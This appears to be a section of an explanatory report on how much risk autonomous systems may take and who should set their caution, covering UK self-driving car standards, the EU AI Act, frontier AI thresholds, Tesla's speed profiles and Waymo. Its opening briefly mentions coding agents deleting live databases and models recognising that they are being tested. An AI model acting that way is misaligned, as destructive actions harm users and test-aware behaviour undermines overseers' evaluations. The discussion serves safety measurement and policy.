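A developer who can't measure the rate of a severe harm can still report an upper bound on it and the test conditions behind that bound. For a coding agent, the report might say, "In 30,000 test tasks with this model and this permission mode, the agent never deleted a live database. In tasks like these, the true rate could be as high as one in 10,000." The developer should also report how often the model appeared to recognise the tests and how many of the tasks gave it access to a live database, because if only 300 did, the upper bound for tasks with that access is 1%.

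It is often easier to show that one setting is safer than another than to estimate how often either will fail. If a strict setting stops 95 of 100 planted attacks and a loose one stops 80, the strict one is probably safer against attacks of that kind, even though nobody knows how often real attacks occur. Near misses and minor injuries can also show within weeks that a change has made things worse. Their absence is weaker evidence that the change is safe, since severe failures may have a different cause.

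The words "safe to one in a million" need either three million relevant trials or a model whose assumptions about noise somebody has checked at that level. Without one of these, the number is a guess, and a plain "we don't know" gives whoever must approve the setting more to work with. (The next section covers how much risk they should accept.)

When a single failure would be intolerable, it is often better to limit the harm a failure can do, whatever the value of λ. Designers can make a delivery robot too light and slow to kill anyone, or withhold the live database password from an agent. Someone should test these limits, which takes an afternoon of weighing the robot or trying the login. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet.

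## Choosing how much risk is acceptable

A company that has measured how often its robots hurt people at each conservatism setting still has to choose a setting. Regulators and safety engineers have four main methods for deciding how much harm to allow, which can lead to four different limits for the same machine.

### Four answers for one warehouse robot

Imagine a fleet of robots that carry pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. The figures below are invented.

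| λ | Serious injuries per decade | Cost of lost output per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | none |
| 2 | 4 | £0.4 million |
| 3 | 2 | £1.2 million |
| 4 | 1 | £2.7 million |

Before the robots arrived, forklift drivers did the same work and caused ten serious injuries a decade.

Cost-benefit analysis puts a price on injuries and identifies the setting with the lowest total cost. Suppose the company values avoiding a serious injury at £200,000. The total cost is £1.6 million at λ = 1, £1.2 million at λ = 2, £1.6 million at λ = 3 and £2.9 million at λ = 4, so the company would choose λ = 2. At £500,000 per injury, it would choose λ = 3. Even if everyone agreed on the price, the method would offset one person's losses against another's gains. Choosing λ = 2 over λ = 3 saves the company £0.8 million but leaves two more people seriously hurt, and the total cost is the same whether or not anybody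 compensates them.

British workplace law gives more weight to the person at risk. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, they must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Moving from λ = 2 to λ = 3 costs twice the value of the injuries it prevents, and moving from λ = 3 to λ = 4 costs 7.5 times as much. An employer who considers a cost more than three times the benefit grossly disproportionate would therefore choose λ = 3. But the judgment does not set a multiplier, and the employer makes the first estimate. The rule also lets an employer leave a machine dangerous if every precaution is expensive enough.

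A comparison with human performance would permit λ = 1, since eight injuries are fewer than the forklift drivers' ten. This test is easy to understand, and it ensures that replacing the forklifts reduces injuries as long as the robots do no more work than the forklifts did. But it uses the drivers' record as the standard without justifying it. Moving to λ = 2 would prevent four more injuries at £100,000 each, and a company that only has to beat the forklifts has no reason to make that change. The result also depends on which drivers are used for comparison. If careful drivers would have caused only five injuries, λ = 1 would fail the test and λ = 2 would pass.

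The last method sets an absolute ceiling, such as one serious injury per decade, whatever it costs to meet. Only λ = 4 meets that ceiling. A ceiling protects people whose injuries would otherwise be outweighed by other people's savings, but it doesn't account for what happens if the machine can't meet it. If robots at λ = 4 are too slow to pay for themselves, the company may bring back the forklifts and their ten injuries a decade. Verification is also slow, since by the rule of three one warehouse would need 30 years without an injury to show that it was under the ceiling.

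Regulators can combine these methods. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 is intolerable for most workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is one in 10,000. Below these limits, the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable still applies.

### Which human driver?

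For self-driving cars, Britain chose the human comparison and then had to decide which human to use. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, put forward three candidates. The car could be

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver,
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or
- safer overall than the average human driver.

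In the warehouse, "safer than average" would allow λ = 1, and "as safe as a careful driver" would require λ = 2. The no-fault standard might rule out every setting, because even at λ = 4 the one injury a decade could be the robot's fault.

Everyone who answered the Commissions' consultation agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), but they disagreed about what the standard should be. In January 2022 the Commissions therefore recommended a law requiring the transport secretary to publish a safety standard. The government of the day proposed "competent and careful". In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

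The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles.

The government argues for this benchmark on the grounds that careful drivers are safer than average ones, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If one driver in ten were impaired or distracted and crashed ten times as often as the rest, the average crash rate would be 1.9 times the careful drivers' rate. Replacing every driver with a car that only matched the careful ones would then cut crashes by almost half.

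That calculation assumes that the cars replace average drivers. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT, 2026) warned in its reply to the latest consultation that self-driving vehicles could increase traffic and draw passengers away from public transport. Cars that drive as well as careful humans could meet the Act's first aim and still make the roads more dangerous if many of their passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train.

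### What the public thought the standard meant

The Department for Transport asked for evidence in 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Seven of those organisations made vehicles or the technology for them, 11 represented safety or road-user groups, and none was a university or a disability group. Several respondents thought the benchmark was too low. They argued that it implied accepting the current number of deaths and serious injuries, and that it was unambitious for machines that don't get distracted. Others pointed out that people hold railways and airlines to much stricter standards than drivers. Some objected to comparing machines with human drivers at all, partly because a machine may be consistently wrong in a situation where human drivers' mistakes vary.

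The department also commissioned six public workshops, one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in Norfolk. Participants heard from experts before they discussed the benchmark. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that they broadly accepted it once they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver. They wanted the government to set the standard, and they distrusted safety information directly from manufacturers.

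Participants may have supported a stricter standard than the legal one. When they discussed road incidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. The researchers recommended explaining the benchmark as the standard of "only" the very best drivers. The government's description, "a higher standard than an average driver", also fits someone only slightly better than average.

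A survey by DG Cities found that support for automated vehicles depends heavily on how safe they are compared with a competent and careful driver. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 3.7% of respondents would use a vehicle slightly less safe than such a driver, 36.8% would use one that was equally safe, 56.5% one slightly safer, and about three-quarters one much safer. These answers measure willingness to ride in the vehicle, and a pedestrian might want a different standard.

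### The June 2026 draft

On 17 June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft statement that sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. The department gave three main reasons for not setting it higher.

One reason was that nobody had defined a higher standard. Many of the behaviours that respondents associated with it, such as noticing hazards, were ones they also expected of any careful driver. Another was to be consistent with new United Nations rules for driverless vehicles, which use a similar benchmark. A UN forum adopted those rules a week later, on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They require a vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer to show that it poses no unreasonable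 risk, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The department expected a stricter British standard to add requirements for developers and slow down authorisation. Its remaining reason was that if safer vehicles arrive later, they also start saving lives later.

The argument about delay depends on how far today's vehicles are from meeting a higher standard. The department cites Waymo's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, but cautions that the figures come from one operator and may not apply to others or to British roads. If Waymo could repeat that record in Britain, a stricter standard would probably not delay it for long. It would mostly delay developers with weaker records, whose vehicles are the least certain to save lives by arriving early.

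A government can choose a demanding human benchmark and describe it precisely, which weakens the argument about definition too. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering such a benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems. It would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Excessive caution received less attention. One respondent warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around a vehicle that seemed too cautious. This is a reason to test how other drivers react to a high λ, but a higher safety standard would not necessarily require timid driving, because a car that detects hazards earlier may be able to drive faster and crash less.

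### Behaviours instead of a number

None of the draft's ten principles includes a collision rate. Self-driving vehicles should obey traffic laws, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, and behave predictably. They should interact safely with other road users and emergency services, drive themselves only within the limits of their design, and suit the territory where they operate. They should also improve road safety for everyone without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, so fewer deaths among car passengers wouldn't justify a large rise in deaths among cyclists.

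Some people had suggested a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Collision rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Above all, nobody can count a vehicle's collisions on public roads before it is authorised to drive there. The industry body techUK similarly argued that no single metric will work for every vehicle in every setting.

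These are good reasons not to require a number before authorisation, given how many miles it takes to measure rare crashes, but weaker reasons for having no number later. The transport secretary must assess the whole fleet every year, with more data each time. Without a figure agreed in advance, ministers will decide how many collisions are too many after they have seen the results. The workshop researchers suggested that regulators might need both kinds of measure, with developers showing safe behaviour and providing statistical evidence that their vehicles outperform human drivers.

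The department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. That may be true, but a vehicle could pass every behavioural test and then fail in a situation the tests didn't cover. The principles also give little help to an engineer setting λ. For example, a vehicle must "maintain safe margins" in bad weather, but one engineer could choose a clearance of one metre and another could choose two.

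### Since the consultation closed

The consultation ended on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). CIHT had replied in August that the vehicles should do more than match careful drivers and should measurably reduce deaths and serious injuries. The transport-technology association ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published the day after the deadline, but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Both organisations wanted something measurable, though only CIHT wanted a higher standard.

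In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) questioned whether safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex roads. Witnesses had told the committee about hesitant vehicles and unexpected manoeuvres that caused risk.

MPs debated the regulation of driverless vehicles on 25 November. The transport minister, Justin Madders, confirmed that regulators would continue to monitor the vehicles once they were on the road (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*). The Institute of the Motor Industry used the occasion to repeat a criticism from its consultation reply, that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles.

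By early December the government did not appear to have published its response or a final statement. It plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, according to an answer published by UK Parliament. But since May 2026 companies have been able to apply for permits to run commercial passenger pilots, so the first paying passengers may ride in driverless cars before Britain has decided how safe those cars must be.

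### Acceptable risk under the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and policing. It requires safety measures such that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act sets no number or human benchmark for what counts as acceptable.

That wording does not specify who makes the judgement, but in practice the provider does, because it has to run the risk management process. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider also checks its own compliance before sale. Outside bodies assess only some systems, such as certain biometric ones, though national authorities can investigate any high-risk system later.

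The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that this rule is unworkable, especially if regulators read it narrowly. For example, the warehouse company can always slow its robots a little more, so the rule would require it to keep going beyond λ = 4 until the robots stopped moving.

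Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's 2023 amendments, which required the residual risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable. The amendments allowed providers to consider costs and benefits, and made it more obvious that someone was making a value judgement. The two scholars used negligence law, which requires the precautions a reasonable person would take, and the EU's rules for medical devices as models for what "reasonable" could mean. They thought providers should make the judgement with detailed guidance or involvement from regulators, and with meaningful input from the people affected.

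The final Act moved partly towards reasonableness. Article 9 now covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. "As far as possible" became "as far as technically feasible", but the final text dropped "reasonably" from the judgement of residual risk. A strict reader could still insist on λ = 4, which is technically feasible even though it costs £1.5 million per injury prevented. A company that preferred λ = 3 could point to another part of the article, which calls for "an appropriate balance" in meeting the Act's requirements. Both readings are arguable until courts or regulators interpret these phrases.

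Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the final Act for focusing on risks without properly weighing them against benefits. The omission matters most when a system both prevents and causes harm. A diagnostic tool that misses some cancers may still find many that doctors would have missed, and a provider who looks only at its errors could make it too cautious to be useful.

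### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Frontier AI models may have no measured rate of severe harm to judge. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways to set a limit anyway. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much. It might, for example, bar a model from raising the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make the model too dangerous without further safeguards, such as being able to guide a beginner through such an attack.

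Risk thresholds have the advantage of addressing harm, which is what people care about. They also let a regulator compare AI with other dangers and apply the same limit to different models. But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Developers can test capabilities before release, but a capability is only a stand-in for harm. The same capability is more dangerous in a free public chatbot than in a model that a few vetted researchers use.

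Suppose society will accept at most a 0.5-percentage-point increase in the yearly chance of a successful attack, and 1,000 people attempt one each year. An AI model may then raise each person's chance of success by no more than about five in a million. Confirming this directly would take about 600,000 trials without a success, by the rule of three. A developer would instead look for a step that defeats nearly all beginners and test whether the model can get them past it. This is practical, but the limit depends on the guess of 1,000 attempts. If the true number were 10,000, the same capability threshold would allow about ten times the intended risk. Outsiders can't see that assumption unless the developer publishes the calculation.

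Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They recommend giving risk thresholds a more direct role in those decisions if risk estimates become more reliable.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also gives priority to capabilities. Providers of the most capable models can sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act. For each large-scale risk they identify, signatories define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached. They may add estimates of risk or of how the model tends to behave. They must explain and justify how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. They can use other criteria instead for some risks, but not for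 weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation.

The code does not set an acceptable level of harm. Two providers could set their tiers at different levels and both comply, as long as each could justify its choice. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving tiers from a risk threshold, but the code does not require this, so a signatory can set a tier without stating how many deaths or how much damage would be too much.

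### The charge of weakened standards

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to AI developers setting such limits at all. Engineers have long judged nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems against risk thresholds that society came to accept during the Cold War. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and organisations focused on "AI safety" have replaced established methods and terms with vaguer ones, which they call "safety revisionism". They say these groups justify looser limits by appealing to an arms race and speculative existential risks. As a result, they argue, militaries adopt AI faster and at a lower standard of safety, without democratic debate about how much harm to human life is acceptable.

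Capability thresholds are open to this criticism because a company can announce one without saying how much harm it would tolerate. Anthropic's rating of catastrophic risk as "low" has the same weakness, because nobody can compare it with the limits for a reactor or an aircraft.

If nobody could verify a precise number, developers could fairly defend not publishing one, but that wouldn't justify using the system anyway. Khlaaf and West want AI models in defence and critical infrastructure to meet the thresholds that already apply there, so a developer who couldn't show that a model met them would have to keep it out. This rule is sensible for a model that helps to aim a weapon or run a power station, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which has no established threshold and whose harms people still count in different ways.

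## Who should hold the authority

Khlaaf and West object to AI companies setting their own limits. The candidates for setting them are the user, the developer, the deployer, a regulator acting for the public, and the AI system itself. It helps to compare what information each has, what each gains from less caution, who bears the harm, and whom each answers to.

| Candidate | What it knows | What it gains from less caution | Who bears the harm | Whom it answers to |
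|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | How urgent the task is | Time | The user and bystanders | Police, courts, insurers |
| Developer | The system and its test results | Sales and faster growth | Users and bystanders | Shareholders, courts, regulators |
| Deployer | The site and the people in it | Output | Staff, customers and bystanders | Owners, customers, courts |
| Regulator | Reports from many companies | Little directly | The public | Ministers, legislators, courts |
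| AI system | Whatever data it receives | Nothing, unless training rewarded speed | Everyone else | Nobody, except through the people who run it |

### A knob for the passenger

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) is a detailed proposal for letting users control how a self-driving car acts in an unavoidable crash. The user chooses among three settings on a dial. On "altruistic", the car always sacrifices its passenger to save other people. On "egoistic", it always saves the passenger. On "impartial", it minimises the number of deaths.

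Real crashes involve probabilities, so the proposal also includes a continuous dial. The passenger gives their own life a weight between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies each person's weight by that person's chance of death and takes the path with the lower score. Suppose the passenger chooses 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and driving straight on has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.3 and driving on scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, driving on would score 0.28 and the car would drive on, although with equal weights it would still swerve.

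The weight on the other person's life works like λ, since a higher value makes the car give up more to protect people outside it. At a high selfishness setting of 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death.

Contissa and colleagues defend the knob mainly on legal grounds. A driver who saves their own life at a pedestrian's expense can often plead necessity. A programmer who writes the same choice into software months earlier is in no danger, so many courts might reject that defence. If the passenger sets the knob, the defence may apply again because the passenger's own life is at stake. The passenger could still owe compensation, and insurers would presumably charge more for selfish settings. Each legal system would also have to limit how selfish a setting can be, and a manufacturer whose knob offered an illegal setting would share the liability.

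The passenger knows things nobody else does, such as whether there is a child in the car. But the pedestrian has no say, and the insurance premium is a weak substitute for one. Insurers set prices from past claims, and crashes that force a choice between two lives are so rare that any surcharge would be a guess.

### Why everyone might want the choice taken away

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that all drivers would be safer under a single mandatory setting. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) presents their example, in which two people travel in one car and a third travels alone in another. Each person is equally likely to be the one alone, and a crash will kill everyone in one of the cars. If both cars minimise deaths, the lone traveller dies, so each person's risk is a third. If both protect their own passengers, the occupants of either car may die. The average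 is then 1.5 deaths, so each person's risk is a half.

However, an individual driver, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna, does better by being selfish. The table gives her chance of dying, assuming that the two cars are equally likely to control the outcome and that any car she is in uses her setting.

| | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else protects themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
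| Johanna protects herself | 17% | 50% |

Whatever the others do, Johanna cuts her risk by about 17 percentage points by protecting herself. If the others reason the same way, everyone faces a 50% risk instead of the 33% they could all have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller propose that the government bind manufacturers to one rule, which Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

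The argument depends on each person sometimes being the passenger and sometimes being the person the car endangers. Johanna accepts the rule because she is as likely to benefit from it as to be sacrificed by it. A pedestrian who never rides in such a car has no setting to choose and gains nothing when passengers choose selfish ones. That strengthens the case for limiting passengers' choices, but the argument can no longer be that the rule benefits everyone, because some passengers give up protection to make pedestrians safer.

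### Would people ride in such cars?

A mandatory setting cannot save lives if people avoid the cars that have it. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints a study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, who surveyed 1,928 Americans online in 2015. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy a car that protected its passengers and one that minimised deaths. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for the first and 19 for the second. Participants also tended to oppose laws that would require the sacrifice, even when it would save ten people.

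*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* concludes that letting people choose their car's ethical setting might save more lives, at least at first, because more of them would give up driving. Respondents in Britain and Japan gave similar answers, and every mandatory setting attracted fewer hypothetical buyers than a driverless car with no setting specified.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year, and driverless cars doing all the driving would cause 20 under a mandatory rule and 21 with personal settings. If people made 60% of their journeys in driverless cars when allowed personal settings, there would be about 53 deaths a year. If a mandatory rule reduced this share to 50%, there would be 60. The rule would result in fewer deaths only if it kept the share above 59%. In this example, the number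 of people who switch to driverless cars matters far more than how the cars choose between lives, because those choices account for few deaths.

The evidence about buyers is the weak point. People who answer a question about sacrificing their own child may not think about it when they need a taxi, and taxi passengers don't choose which cars the company buys.

### The case for no setting

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that personal settings would mostly be selfish, and that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means of saving the passenger. Under a mandatory setting, the state would use whoever is outnumbered merely as a means of saving the larger group. He compares this to a hospital killing one healthy visitor to give the organs to five dying patients. The killing would save more lives than it took, but even philosophers who care only about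 consequences usually reject it, because everyone would then be afraid to enter a hospital. Bracanović expects similar fear on the roads.

He therefore wants cars with no rule for choosing one life over another, even though he accepts that a mandatory rule would save more lives. The hospital comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the visitor was in no danger before the doctors acted, whereas everyone on a road already faces some risk from traffic, and the mandatory rule lowers the total risk.

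If a car without such a rule always brakes in a straight line, an engineer chose that behaviour, and the person in front bears the remaining risk. The advantage of Bracanović's option is that nobody can buy a better position. But somebody other than the passenger still chooses one behaviour in advance for every car, so the option doesn't avoid the question of authority.

### From unavoidable crashes to everyday caution

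Conservatism parameters affect every minute of driving, including when no crash is imminent, so much of the argument for a passenger-controlled knob fails for them. Necessity requires a present danger, and a passenger who is late for a meeting isn't in one. Freedom of conscience is also a poor reason for leaving the choice to passengers, because they are weighing a few minutes against the risk of injuring someone else. Someone still has to choose a setting, because a car can't drive without some speed and following distance.

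The prisoner's dilemma applies only if users would all prefer general caution to general boldness. Each user may still choose a bold setting, because it saves them time and passes some of the risk to others. But if everyone thinks the time saved is worth the total extra risk, including the risk from other bold cars, they prefer general boldness and there is no dilemma. Which case holds depends on the measured risks and on how people value their time.

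The concern about who bears the risk carries over better. Bracanović quotes an example from a later paper by Bonnefon and colleagues in which two companies' cars both prevent 80% of road deaths. For every 100 original deaths, the first company's cars kill ten passengers and ten pedestrians, while the second company's kill two passengers and 18 pedestrians. Bonnefon and colleagues expect customers to prefer the second company. Small differences in how closely cars pass cyclists or how early they brake could produce this difference without any car having to choose between two lives, and a comparison of total deaths would not reveal it.

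### Tesla's "Mad Max" profile

Tesla already gives its customers a dial for everyday caution. Its driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the owner's manual, lists five speed profiles:

- Sloth stays under the speed limit.
- Chill keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lane.
- Standard matches the flow of traffic.
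- Hurry drives faster and changes lane more often.
- Mad Max is faster than Hurry and changes lane more often still.

The Sloth profile is the default, but the car remembers the driver's last choice. Drivers can switch profiles while driving by rolling a button on the steering wheel.

The driver has less authority than this suggests. According to a column in Electrek, drivers could previously enter exactly how far the car might exceed the speed limit. Version 14 of the software, released in October 2025, replaced that number with the fixed profiles. The driver now picks a profile, and Tesla decides how the car behaves under it. Tesla can also change that behavior later, so a driver who always picks "Hurry" may not always get the same setting. GoAuto's *Sweden opposes Tesla FSD technology* (2026) reports that a 2026 update increased the differences between the profiles.

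The manual also does not give a rate of crashes or traffic violations for any profile, so the driver makes the value judgement without the facts it depends on.

In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max driver assistance mode after reports on social media that cars using it could exceed speed limits. ArenaEV mentions users who had seen it drive more than 15 miles per hour over the limit and roll through stop signs. These anecdotes don't show how often this happened. In a statement quoted in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode* (Shepardson, 2025), the agency put responsibility on "the human behind the wheel". Tesla's manual also tells owners that they are driving at all times.

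Drivers' legal responsibility for their cars did not entitle Tesla to offer them an illegal option, even one they chose themselves. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* describes an earlier version of the FSD software with profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. In the last two, the car could roll through stop signs, which is illegal. Tesla had to recall that software in 2022.

The Mad Max inquiry has had less visible effect. Earlier in the same month, NHTSA had opened a formal investigation of 2.9 million Teslas over reported traffic violations. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that December, covers red lights, wrong-way driving and the misuse of lanes, but doesn't mention Mad Max or speed profiles. In it, NHTSA asks for 33 details about each incident, including the software version and whether the owner had bought the system or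 was on a free trial, but not which profile was selected. The agency also demands vehicle logs, which may record the profile, but investigators would have to extract it to tell whether the bolder profiles led to more violations. By early December 2026, NHTSA did not appear to have published any finding about Mad Max.

European governments are divided over a similar function. Tesla doesn't offer Mad Max in Europe, but drivers there can set the car to exceed the posted limit by an amount they choose. The Swedish Transport Administration recommended in April 2026 that EU countries reject the whole system unless Tesla removes this function. Estonia and Denmark had allowed the system on the grounds that the driver remains responsible for the car's speed. The road-safety group ETSC (2026) argued in September that the function breaches UN and EU rules. EU-wide approval requires support from at least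 15 countries that together have at least 65% of the EU's population.

Holding the driver responsible gives the police someone to fine, but it doesn't protect a cyclist the car passes at high speed. It also can't work when the car has no driver. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, opened for review on 9 October, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. The agency lists four reported incidents, three from social media, and no crashes. According to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, the agency estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and must decide by about 21 January 2027 whether to investigate. The passengers in these cars are customers, so if the allegation is true, Tesla is responsible.

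### Waymo's choice for its whole fleet

Waymo changed its software to make its cars "confidently assertive" so that they would disrupt traffic less and the company could expand in San Francisco. Passengers could not adjust how assertive the cars were, and Waymo has not published either the old or the new settings.

A developer knows the most about the risk and is in a good position to make such a judgement. Waymo, for example, can replay recorded journeys with a new setting, compare millions of miles of driving before and after a change, and reverse the change overnight. But the developer also has the most to gain from taking the risk, because a car that finishes a journey sooner can carry another passenger.

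In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. US drivers must stop for these buses because children may be crossing. NHTSA had begun investigating in October after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 cases during the autumn, including several after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. No injuries were reported.

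The recall came soon after newspapers described the more assertive driving, but there is no public evidence that the driving change led to the recall. A car might pass a school bus because its settings favour progress, but it might also have misread the bus's signals or applied the wrong traffic rule. Separating these explanations would require information that Waymo has but the public lacks, namely the rate of such failures in each software version and a list of what changed between versions.

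The Austin case also shows how little power the people at risk had. The school district knew exactly where and when children would be crossing, but it could only ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding and leaving buses, and Waymo declined. Waymo did have to answer to NHTSA, which could force a recall, but only after the cars had repeatedly passed the buses.

### Deployers and risk appetite

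Another view is that the organisation that deploys the system should set the conservatism parameter. Companies often write down their risk appetite, meaning the kinds and amounts of risk they will accept to pursue their aims. A bank might tolerate small losses from card fraud but none from money laundering. On this view, a model should estimate the probability that something will go wrong, and the bank should decide what probability is too high. The threshold then stays outside the model, in a setting that managers can read, approve and change.

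Because of this separation, data scientists don't have to guess how much a bank minds losing a customer, and managers don't have to understand neural networks. Two banks can use the same model with different thresholds, and either can change its policy without retraining the model. An auditor can also see whether a bad outcome came from a wrong estimate or too lax a threshold.

Deployers can't always make this choice, however. The decay rate k is part of a learned barrier's training objective, and a chatbot's trained tendency to refuse isn't stored as a separate number. Developers who want deployers to choose would need to design systems that allow it, like the policies that take a cost limit as an input.

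The larger problem is that a company's risk appetite concerns risks to the company. Suppose a chatbot's wrong refusal costs the deployer £1 in lost business, and a harmful answer causes £10,000 of damage. If the deployer bore all the damage, under the break-even rule it would refuse whenever the chance of harm was above 0.01%. If strangers bore 95% of it, the deployer's own loss would be £500, and its threshold would rise to 0.2%, about 20 times as high. The managers who set that higher threshold might have calculated correctly and followed every internal procedure.

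An organisation's risk appetite is a good basis for settings that can harm only the organisation itself, such as how often a warehouse robot may drop the company's own stock. A deployer also knows its site better than a distant developer does, which is a reason to let it choose more caution, but not less, where others are exposed to harm.

### Regulators

Regulators can represent people whose interests no one else considers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which the severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The companies would set these thresholds themselves, with input from governments and others.

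In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, advise policymakers and companies on setting risk thresholds. They propose thresholds for some of the risks in eight categories, including weapons, cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. They recommend acting before harm occurs and aiming for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because data are scarce and the models change quickly.

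Many experts want to take the decision away from the companies. In a survey of experts on AI risk, support for having third parties set the thresholds ranged from 51% to 78%. Experts who agree on a third party may still disagree about whether it should be a government agency, a standards body or a private auditor. These would differ in what they know and whom they answer to.

One objection is that regulators are too slow. Tesla can change every car's behaviour with a software update, while European governments were still arguing in late September about a function the Swedish authority had addressed in its letter of April 2026. Slowness matters less for limits that rarely need to change, such as a rule that no profile may exceed the speed limit near a school.

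A lack of expertise is harder to remedy. An agency can't ask for the right data unless it understands which settings exist, and NHTSA's December letter shows how easily a relevant setting can be left off a list. Even an expert agency depends on the company for most of its evidence. It can require companies to report results for each setting, but someone still has to be able to judge whether the tests were good or merely convenient.

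Regulators can also be captured and come to serve the industry they supervise. This can happen without corruption, because companies have the staff to answer every consultation and often employ the people who know the technology best, while pedestrians have neither advantage. Capture would be worse than an open choice by the developer in one respect, because the public would believe that someone independent had checked the number. Publishing the evidence and reasons for each threshold makes capture easier for outsiders to notice.

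None of these objections shows that a company would choose better on behalf of strangers. They count most against having a regulator pick exact values of λ for thousands of products, and much less against having it set a limit that those values must respect. (The next section covers ways of sharing the authority.)

### Asking the people affected

A regulator may still misjudge what the public wants, and asking people directly is difficult because their answers depend on the role they imagine themselves in. Participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' studies approved of other people using cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but were reluctant to buy such cars themselves. A survey that asks only about riding in a car will therefore tend to favour passengers. A fairer survey would ask the same people what they want as passengers and as pedestrians, then show them where their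 answers conflict.

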